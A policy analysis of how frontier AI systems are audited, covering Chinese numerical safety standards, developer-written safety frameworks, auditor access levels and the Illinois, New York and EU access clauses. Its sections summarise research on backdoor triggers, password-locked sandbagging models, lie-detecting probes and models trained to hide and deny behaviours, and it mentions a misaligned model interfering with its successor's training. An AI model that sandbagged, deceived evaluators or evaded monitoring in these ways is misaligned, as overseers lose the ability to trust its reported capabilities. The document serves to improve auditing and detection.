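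### Numerical duties

China's rules for generative AI come closest to giving assessors a number for every requirement. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set sample sizes and pass marks for the safety assessments that companies submit when they file a service with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China (2025) then issued a national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, which kept the main numbers and took effect on 1 November 2025. The agency classes it as a recommended standard, but it is meant to support the filing process.

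| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

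"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks, including inciting separatism, age discrimination and disclosing trade secrets. A separate rule bars a company from using any data source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

The 2025 standard sets out each item in almost exactly the form of a checkable requirement, with an evaluation method, the expected results and a judgement. The service is compliant if the assessor obtains all the required results, and otherwise it is not. The standard even uses numbers to illustrate everyday words such as "convenient". Users must have a convenient way to stop the company from training on what they type, and the standard gives the example of an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

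A precise pass mark can still depend on a vague category. One of the 31 risks is harm to the "national image", and another is a violation of business ethics. If two reviewers disagree about whether 30 of 1,000 answers harm the national image, one could find 91 per cent acceptable and pass the model, while the other finds 88 per cent acceptable and fails it. Companies must draw up their own procedures for identifying each risk, which may help their reviewers agree with one another but not with reviewers elsewhere. The company also builds the bank of test questions, and the 2024 document lets it carry out the assessment itself.

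Some clauses are written as tests but give the assessor nothing definite to check. For example, companies that train on foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. To verify this, the assessor checks whether the two are reasonably matched, and the expected result is a reasonable proportion.

Chance can also split the verdict. Suppose everyone agrees on how to judge each answer, and a model gives acceptable answers 91 per cent of the time. If an auditor draws 1,000 questions from a very large bank, the standard error of the result is

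$$\sqrt{\frac{0.91 \times 0.09}{1000}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. The model would pass about 88 per cent of such tests, so two auditors with separate samples would reach opposite verdicts roughly one time in five. At 93 per cent they would almost never disagree. A numerical rule works well for models that are comfortably good or bad, and for borderline models it also needs to state whether a failed test may be repeated.

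### When the developer writes the standard

Opponents of the Illinois bill argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is fairly modest because it compares a developer with its own framework rather than an outside measure of safety. Using the developer's own framework is a reasonable answer to the lack of standards, but it creates a different problem because the developer writes much of what the auditor will check.

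The argument that this rewards vague frameworks has four premises:

1. The audit compares the developer's conduct with the developer's own framework.
2. The developer chooses how precise the framework is.
3. A precise commitment is easier to break, and easier to catch someone breaking, than a vague one.
4. An adverse finding costs the developer more than a vague framework does.

If all four hold, a developer that wants a clean report should promise as little as possible and keep its promises vague. The audit would then be harmful as well as uninformative, because careful developers would get bad reports for missing ambitious targets while evasive ones got good reports.

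The first premise holds for the framework itself, although an Illinois audit also covers duties that the developer didn't write. It is hard to dispute that precise promises are easier to break. The cost comparison is more open to challenge. Companies were already publishing frameworks before any state required an audit, so they must have seen some advantage in making public commitments. But breaking a commitment carried no statutory fine then. In Illinois it could carry one from 2028, and a company's lawyers will presumably consider that when they review the next draft.

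China's 2024 document required measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the 2025 standard, the company sets the number itself and announces it. If a company chose 500, an auditor could easily check its compliance, but the company would almost never have to suspend anyone.

#### Minimum contents

A legislature can limit the developer's freedom by listing what a framework must contain. The ten topics Illinois requires prevent a developer from leaving out, say, the security of its model weights, but it can still be vague about them. For example, the Act requires a developer to describe how it approaches "using third parties" to assess risk, and Tarn could write that it consults outsiders where useful. One auditor might object, on a fair reading of the Act, that this doesn't describe how Tarn does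 anything, but another could accept it.

The EU Code's requirement for measurable tiers is stronger because it regulates how developers state their commitments as well as what those commitments cover. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) has also published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, with example wording that any developer can copy. Developers can therefore no longer excuse vagueness by saying that nobody knows what a framework should look like.

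#### Liability for false statements

The Illinois ban on false or misleading statements also covers what large developers say about following their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Tarn would violate the ban if it announced that independent experts had reviewed every release when none had.

However, this rule only partly answers the argument, because fear of liability also gives developers another reason to write vague sentences like "We take biological risk seriously," which are very hard to prove false. The word "misleading" helps a little. If a vague passage led most readers to believe that outside experts routinely took part, and they never did, the Attorney General would have a case, though a harder one than a case about a missed deadline.

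#### Reporting the vagueness

The New York bill that would introduce third-party verification addresses vague frameworks most directly. The verifier would have to report where a framework "may require additional clarity and detail" for anyone to assess compliance, and identify public statements by the developer that were inconsistent with the verifier's findings (New York State Assembly, 2026). Developers would have less reason to keep a framework vague, because the vagueness would itself lead to an unfavourable finding.

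The bill would not require the developer to rewrite anything. The verifier would publish a summary of its report within 60 days, but state regulations would set the summary's required contents, which might not include the findings on clarity. Even so, officials could inspect the full report, and a developer would find it hard to justify leaving a paragraph unchanged after its verifier had criticized it three years in a row.

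Illinois auditors could do much the same without waiting for New York. The Act requires them to describe their methodology and whether the developer "substantially complied", and it doesn't stop them from also listing the commitments they found too vague to assess. Vague commitments would no longer produce clean findings if auditors left them out of the verdict and said so. If auditors instead count them as kept, the argument against letting developers write their own standards is largely right about Illinois.

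### Rewriting a vague commitment

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives an example of wording that auditors will find in published frameworks: "we may also solicit external expert input…". A developer cannot break this commitment, because it complies whether or not it consults any experts.

Suppose Tarn has this sentence in its framework and wants to make it checkable. Changing "may" to "will" would help, because asking nobody would then be a breach. But Tarn could still comply by sending one email to a friendly professor, about any model at any time.

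Tarn needs to state what the experts will review, so it specifies that they will review the biological risk assessment for each version of a model before Tarn releases that version. An opinion on an earlier version no longer counts, so the extra two weeks of training would have required a new opinion.

The requirement also has to produce evidence for the auditor. The experts must give written, dated opinions, because a phone call would leave only people's memories of it. Tarn will keep these opinions and whatever it sent the experts, so the auditor can check whether they had enough material to review or only a slide presentation.

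That leaves the decision rule, which has to settle who counts as an expert, how many Tarn needs and how late is too late. The finished commitment might read:

> Before Tarn releases any version of a frontier model, two outside experts will each give Tarn a written, dated opinion on the biological risk assessment for that version. An outside expert has at least five years' paid experience in biosecurity or infectious-disease research, and has done no other paid work for Tarn in the previous two years. Tarn will keep each opinion, and everything it sent the expert, for five years. Tarn breaks this commitment if it releases a version without two such opinions dated at least seven days before the release.

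Suppose two auditors review the same file. Tarn released a version on 20 March, and the opinions on it are dated 8 March and 15 March. The later opinion came only five days before the release, so both auditors must find a breach, even if one of them thinks the delay was harmless. That auditor can say so when discussing how serious the breach was. The two might still disagree about whether a job in hospital infection control counts as infectious-disease research, but Tarn could prevent that by naming the eligible experts in the framework.

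Tarn's engineers would have a more serious objection. If they release a new version every week, they will need 104 expert opinions a year. They would ask for an exemption for small updates, which would make the requirement vague again unless "small" were defined. Tarn could instead require new opinions only when further training has used more than 1 per cent of the computation of the original run. Two auditors could apply that rule if they had the computing records. But brief fine-tuning can use far less than 1 per cent and still remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

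### Meeting the number while the risk remains

Another gap in the rewritten commitment is that Tarn could release the model even if both experts wrote that it was too dangerous. Tarn would only have to file their opinions and wait seven days, and the auditor would have to find full compliance. Tarn could add a requirement that its head of safety answer every objection in writing, which would make ignoring the experts more embarrassing but would not prevent it.

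The Chinese pass marks have this weakness on a larger scale. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The pass mark also applies to the overall score, not to each risk separately. A question bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each type of discrimination. With those minimums, a model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 questions on gender discrimination, and good answers to everything else, would score 97.5 per cent.

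The numbers also cover some dangers much better than others. The 2024 document tells companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help create biological and chemical weapons. These dangers are close to the catastrophic risks in the Illinois law, but the document doesn't name them among the 31 listed risks or set a separate sample size or pass mark for them. An assessor can therefore give a company full marks on the tests without learning much about these dangers.

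Companies can also raise their scores without improving their models by the same amount. The 2025 standard suggests training a model on a bank of risky questions and then retesting it. That is sensible as training, but if the company reuses those questions in its official assessment, the model may pass because it has learned the answers. The EU Code's glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is valid.

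The Code tries to guard against narrow compliance in two further ways. Developers must include open-ended testing for behaviour nobody predicted, and everyone is to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Both measures make it harder to follow the Code's wording while ignoring the risk. They also make auditors less likely to agree with each other, because no one can set a pass mark in advance for a finding nobody expected.

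A precise rule can set a bad threshold, but critics can see and challenge it, so a vague rule isn't necessarily safer. If a rule allows 10 per cent of answers to be unacceptable, anyone can object that this is too many and campaign for 1 per cent. If the rule asked only for "appropriate" safety, a developer could apply the same 10 per cent privately and nobody outside would know.

It is better to set a precise minimum and require written reasons for the rest. The Code already does some of this by requiring a developer to give the AI Office a detailed justification for considering a model's risks acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. An auditor can check that the justification exists, that it covers the released version and that none of those conditions has occurred. Judging whether the justification is convincing, or whether Tarn should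 have listened to its two experts, requires an adequacy assessment.

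## How much access an audit needs

How much access an audit needs depends on the claim being checked. Suppose Tarn claims that its latest model scored 64 per cent on a set of virology questions, that filters stop the public from getting the model's answers to them, and that it excluded a list of dangerous research papers from the training data. An auditor who can only chat with the model could learn something about the filters, less about the score and almost nothing about the papers.

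### Documents and averages

An auditor can check some claims without access to the model. The auditor can read a framework to see what it covers, and check the company's records to see who signed a test result. Public statements are a poor substitute for those records. Brundage and colleagues point out that such statements rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

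An outcome gap between groups needs access to the model, but only to its outputs. If a hiring tool accepts 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, it has a gap of 15 percentage points, and nothing inside the model could change that figure. The auditor mainly needs enough applications to submit. With $m$ applications from each group, and acceptance rates near one half, the standard error of the measured gap is

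$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{m} + \frac{0.25}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{m}}$$

With 50 applications from each group, the standard error of the difference in success rates can be as high as 10 percentage points, which is too large to measure a 15-point gap with any confidence. It falls to at most 1 point with 5,000 applications from each group.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also describes its advantages. Black-box access works regardless of the model's internal design, carries less risk than deeper access, and lets the auditor repeat tests easily. The results also show how the system would behave in practice, but only if the developer passes on the model's real answers.

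### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of leading models had, as far as the public knew, black-box access and a little documentation. Their case that this could not support a rigorous audit runs roughly as follows:

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try.
2. An auditor with black-box access learns only about the inputs tried, and so can show that a failure exists but not that none does.
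3. Some serious failures happen only on unusual inputs that ordinary tests miss.
4. Access to the model's internals, and to records of how the developer built it, gives an auditor evidence about such failures that queries do not.
5. A rigorous audit has to cover a model's worst behaviour as well as its typical behaviour.

It follows that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

There are too many possible inputs for an auditor to try them all. Suppose somebody tampered with Tarn's training data so that the model drops its safeguards whenever a message contains one particular sequence of five words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such sequences, so an auditor who tried a million at random would have practically no chance of finding the right one.

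Several techniques support the case for giving auditors access to a model's internals. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. An auditor can also alter the activations directly to look for failures that are hard to trigger with prompts. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box tester would compare its replies to conservatives and liberals, while a white-box tester could check whether the activations contain any information about the user's politics. If they don't, the model has nothing to base the flattery on, which is better evidence that it doesn't flatter users than many even-handed replies would be.

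White-box access doesn't provide guarantees either. Casper and colleagues call white-box and outside-the-box access necessary for rigour but not sufficient. They acknowledge that thoroughly analysing large models was still an unsolved problem, and that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones.

The premise about worst behaviour is the most debatable because it depends on what the auditor has to establish. An auditor measuring the hiring gap needs an average and can get it from outputs. The argument is much stronger for claims that a model cannot or will never do something, which make up much of a frontier AI framework.

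### The strength of safeguards

If safeguards fail on a fraction $p$ of requests, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ random requests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives $p \approx 3/n$. An auditor who sees no failure in 3,000 random requests can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. If users send a million such requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The bound also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their requests at random.

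*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out that the worst behaviour a tester finds with prompts is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and proposes that testers also modify the model's weights or activations. In its experiments, the success of some of these tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompts the researchers had held back, and fine-tuning on a few examples gave a conservative estimate of how the model would cope with unfamiliar prompts.

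Tarn could fairly object that its customers can't alter the weights, so a failure after tampering isn't a failure of the product. The objection is weaker if customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal the weights. Even if neither is possible, the correlation gives the auditor a reason to look harder for prompts that work.

An auditor also needs a version of the model without safeguards. Under the framework described earlier, Tarn must add extra protection once a model answers 60 per cent of the virology questions correctly. Suppose the released version refuses most of them and scores 4 per cent, while a version without safeguards scores 64 per cent. An auditor who tested only the released version would wrongly conclude that Tarn didn't need the extra protection. The auditor still has to test the released version to learn whether its safeguards work.

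Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, therefore asks the European Commission to make clear that its evaluators can test both versions. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Charnock and colleagues call the unprotected version "helpful-only", meaning the developer has left out the training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They also want testers to be able to switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and replies. They count all this as black-box access because the tester still sees only text. An auditor with black-box access may therefore be able to do far more than a customer.

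### Hidden capabilities

A helpful-only model may still sandbag, which means concealing its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. Uuk quotes METR, which admitted that its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied what access would help auditors detect sandbagging. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other three were honest, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

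In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small programs trained here to recognise deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. The transcripts and prompts misled it most. The probes did better and detected signs of deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits triggered them too.

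In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But it sometimes improved the other models as well, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The team found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than chance.

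This is less of a problem for a compliance audit. To find out whether Tarn's model can answer 60 per cent of the questions, an auditor needs its best score, not the reason an earlier score was lower. The most valuable access for this purpose would be permission to train a copy of the model briefly. The training would have to use the same kind of task as the test, because demonstrations from other tasks did not work. The evidence is also limited to ten models, five of them from a practice round, and one team of investigators. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own.

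### Varying access, data and computing power together

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far more queries or computing power could make up for an auditor's limited access. Most of the debate treats access as the only thing an auditor might lack.

The researchers first choose something to audit and a measure of success. A probe stands in for the auditor, taking whatever the auditor is allowed to see and producing a finding. They train the probe on examples with known answers, test it on new ones, and repeat this for every combination of access, number of queries and probe size. For each combination, they keep the best result from a range of probe designs.

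They then plot the results with lines like the contours on a map, each joining combinations of access and queries that perform equally well. If a line connects deep access and few queries with shallow access and many queries, the auditor can use either combination. The results show the least that an auditor could achieve with given resources, because somebody might design a better probe. The method is for researchers, since a real auditor wouldn't have every level of access or know the right answers.

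| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate an outcome gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect substituted answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The small classifiers take five numbers and give a yes-or-no answer. Like larger models, they compute it in stages called layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer, and further levels added the activations of the three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

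#### Estimating an outcome gap

The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for treating two groups differently and penalising others for it, to produce a wide range of gaps between the groups. They judged the probes by the average size of their errors. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, using many queries instead of few cut this error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access cut it by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no answers were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

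#### Detecting substituted answers

In this task, a dishonest developer receives one query and returns the model's response to another. The researchers chose replacements that reversed the answer but had a similar level of confidence. The probe had to classify each response as genuine or substituted.

They measured success by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A probe gives each response a suspicion score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

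$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{dishonest}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{dishonest}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

Suppose three dishonest responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. A dishonest response outscores an honest one in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, nearest the input, added another 0.05. Full access therefore averaged only about 0.69 across all the budgets, including very small ones. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

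This also limits what an auditor can learn from the experiment on outcome gaps. Ten thousand queries would produce a very precise estimate of the gap, but if the developer had substituted the answers, the estimate would not describe the model being audited. Access to activations makes substitution easier to notice. A determined developer could fake those too, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder because the false activations would have to be consistent across several layers.

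#### Detecting lies

For the third task the researchers used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, all with publicly available weights. The lies came from existing transcripts in which users asked whether a statement was true and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. As access increased, it also received a summary of the reply's word probabilities and then activations from up to six of the model's layers.

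| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The figures are averages across the models. Adding one layer of activations helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. The layer nearest the output supplied nearly all the benefit, adding 0.13, while each additional layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

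The results differed a lot between models, however. Using only the reply text, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, access to deeper layers continued to help, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of Gemma could leave an auditor of Mistral with far too little access.

The same probes did much worse on other kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the model had changed its usual answer because the user seemed to intend harm, the probes did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More training transcripts often made performance on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, probably because the probes were learning details peculiar to the original kind. More access also sometimes made performance on unfamiliar lies worse.

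Even an AUROC of 0.99 would not make each flag reliable. If one reply in 100 is a lie, a detector that catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest replies will flag 95 lies and 495 honest replies out of 10,000.

#### From small classifiers to frontier models

Each small classifier has fewer than 900 parameters, which is enough to show that an outcome gap depends only on outputs at any model size, and that no one can tell from a bare "yes" which question produced it. But the figures don't carry over to larger models. An extra hidden layer might be more or less useful to an auditor when the model has hundreds of layers and writes essays, and the auditor would have to decide how to turn an essay into a number before measuring a gap. The lie-detection results are closer to frontier conditions, though they cover one task and use lies from a benchmark.

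The contour charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, as scored on the test data. The averages are a safer guide, because a real auditor can't rerun an audit 64 times and then look up which run was right.

### Diminishing returns

These results support the objection to Casper and colleagues that deeper access soon stops being worth the effort. The strongest evidence for this comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

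With ordinary chat, one of the agent's guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent by having a second AI model write many varied openings for the target to continue. No white-box tool did as well overall, and one that altered the activations to make the target more honest lowered success to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes underused a tool, couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess.

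The result reflects the investigator's ability as much as its access, and a human specialist might make better use of the same activations. The winning tool also needed more access than a customer's chat window provides, because the target had to continue raw text without the usual division between user and assistant. Its advantage came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and it largely disappeared on the hardest models.

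Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another. Charnock and colleagues say that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. For example, a hidden trigger would be very hard to find without white-box access, even with the full training data. The two positions are closer than they look, because whether one resource can replace another depends on the claim being audited. More queries work well for checking an average but do nothing to expose a substituted yes-or-no answer. Auditors therefore often don't need every kind of access, but extra queries may be useless as a replacement for activations.

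### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to resist deep access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator could use output probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Even an honest firm with several clients might carry one client's know-how to another.

In reply, Casper and colleagues point to de facto white-box access, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers. An auditor could also write tests using a mock model and mock data, then have the developer run them on the real ones. For more flexible work, auditors could visit a secure room at the company, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may threaten trade secrets more than auditors do, because AI companies keep hiring each other's researchers.

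These are good answers to a blanket refusal, but they don't settle every request. Withholding the weights isn't always enough to protect them, because an outsider could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of weights and activations, while sharing a small subset of the weights might do no harm. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for deciding disputes over particular requests. Without one, the developer decides, and its motive for refusing could as easily be to hide a poor safety record as to protect a valuable secret.

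### The contents of the training data

Developers make several kinds of claim about training data. They may say that they excluded dangerous research, respected copyright or kept test questions out.

An auditor with access only to the model can try a membership inference test, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. The test relies on models usually predicting text they were trained on better than new text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings, because models see an enormous amount of text only a few times and new text often closely resembles old text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper used a stronger method, which requires training many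 comparison models. It could succeed, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an auditor who accuses Tarn of using a paper can't work out an upper limit for the rate of false accusations. The auditor must show that the model would probably have behaved differently without the paper, which nobody can observe without retraining the model. Comparing the paper with others written after training ended doesn't solve this, because newer papers differ in topic and language, and the test may just be detecting their age.

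Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions. One is to plant something random in a document before publishing it. If the owner adds a random nine-digit number, the auditor can rank all billion possibilities by how well the model predicts each one. If the model never saw the document, the true number has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. Another exception is to watermark the data. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes invisible marks that a verifier can look for using only a model's outputs, as long as the developer doesn't try to defeat them.

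The remaining exception is getting the model to reproduce long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering text from books this way, though not always successfully. A long verbatim passage is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, but a failed attempt is very little evidence that it wasn't.

An auditor can do more with a developer's help. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) compare each suspect document with similar ones known to be absent from the training data. The method needs the probability the model assigns to each token. If only one of 99 comparison documents shows as much evidence of having been in the training data as the suspect does, the suspect gets a p-value of 0.02. The method can also produce a list of suspects while limiting the expected share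 of false accusations. The guarantee weakens if the comparison documents differ systematically from the suspects.

The test also needs some documents whose status is already known, and Niu and colleagues suggest that the developer might supply this information. An auditor would then be using Tarn's labels to check Tarn's own claim. The test starts by assuming that a document was absent and looks for evidence that it was present. Finding no such evidence wouldn't prove Tarn's claim that the dangerous papers were absent.

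To verify a claim of exclusion, the auditor needs to search the data and see how Tarn filtered it. Direct inspection can reveal things that the people who assembled the data missed. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that uncovered hateful content and material related to child abuse. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, the developer lists excluded topics and sources. At the middle level, it also estimates how much dangerous material got past its filters. At the highest, it explains its whole selection process and lets evaluators run controlled searches of the data. An auditor would need this highest level to search for Tarn's forbidden papers by name.

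Reading the data may still not reveal what the model learned from it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers told one model to be obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, sometimes showed a preference for cats too. As the title indicates, the effect may be specific to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, so it is not yet a reason to distrust data audits in general.

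The auditor also has to know that Tarn trained the model on the data it handed over. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes cryptographic proofs that show which data a developer used in fine-tuning without revealing the data. This would address much of the concern about confidentiality. But Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

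### What outside evaluators get, and for how long

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining access to the model, information about it and time. They designed the levels for testing dangerous capabilities, not for compliance audits.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text only, including a helpful-only version and the model's written reasoning, with filters on or off | Topics and sources excluded from training, the system prompt, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
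| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1 plus detailed test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of training data and full reports of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues similarly want access to match the scope of the audit and the level of assurance it is meant to give.

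Practice fell well short of this in January 2026, when Charnock and colleagues could find no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed frontier model, or of a frontier developer disclosing more about its training data than AL1 requires. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week with each model. By September 2026, major companies had committed to giving outsiders access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure the results would be useful.

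Theusefulness of any kind of access depends partly on how long evaluators have it. In a week, they can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Deeper access can partly make up for limited time, since evaluators who can see output probabilities need fewer samples to get an accurate estimate. Uuk wants the length of an evaluation to reflect the model's complexity and risk, with the power to extend it.

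Evaluators also need to start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a nearly finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. A misaligned model could, for instance, interfere with its successor's training. These tests also miss the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

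Besides the delay, a longer evaluation gives the model more time to change. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during the 20 business days that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the one the company releases. Tarn's two extra weeks of training would fit within that period.

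## The access that laws and agreements give

Tarn's first auditor asked for the records of the biological tests, and Tarn's lawyers refused on security grounds. Whether a developer can lawfully refuse depends on the access clause in the law that requires the audit. These clauses are short, and a few words greatly affect what an auditor can demand.

### The wording of the clauses

In Illinois, the auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These expressly include unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act, so Tarn couldn't hide a page from its auditor by redacting it from its published framework. But the developer may impose security protocols to protect cybersecurity, national security, public safety or its business secrets. It can restrict note-taking and copying, stop the auditor from keeping or removing anything, and require the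 auditor to read everything on its premises.

The Act doesn't require these protocols to be reasonable. A protocol strict enough to make the audit impossible would presumably breach the right to access, but the Act provides no quick way to settle a dispute over this during the audit.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has much the same clause with some important additions. It would give a compliance auditor "timely" access to records, personnel, systems and all other information reasonably necessary. The word "personnel" would let the auditor interview the engineers who ran a test, and it would be hard to argue that "systems" excludes the model. For these audits, the bill keeps the Illinois list of restrictions that a developer may impose.

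The bill is tougher on developers when an IVO judges whether their safeguards are good enough. Security protocols would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to report any material limit on its scope, access or information. A developer that withheld records from an IVO would face the bill's daily penalties. Compliance auditors would have no express duty to report what a developer refused them, an odd omission because they would examine more companies than the IVOs.

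The New York State Assembly bill leaves more to the regulator. The verifier would get everything the developer had submitted to the responsible state office, unredacted versions of what it had published, and "any other materials reasonably necessary". By 1 July 2028, the office would have to set the level of access that allows a meaningful assessment. It could adopt something like the three levels Charnock and colleagues propose and raise them in a later annual review without new legislation, but it could also set them too low. The verifier would also have to check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, which Illinois does not expressly require of its auditors.

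The broadest access clause covers government evaluations, not private audits. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access when it evaluates a general-purpose model, including to the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. Access can extend to everything the developer's own employees have. The regulation doesn't mention a version of the model without safeguards, which Uuk had asked for, but employee-level access would include such a version if the developer's staff use one.

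The developer must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify a minimum connection speed. Without a minimum, a developer could provide an interface too slow for anyone to finish the tests.

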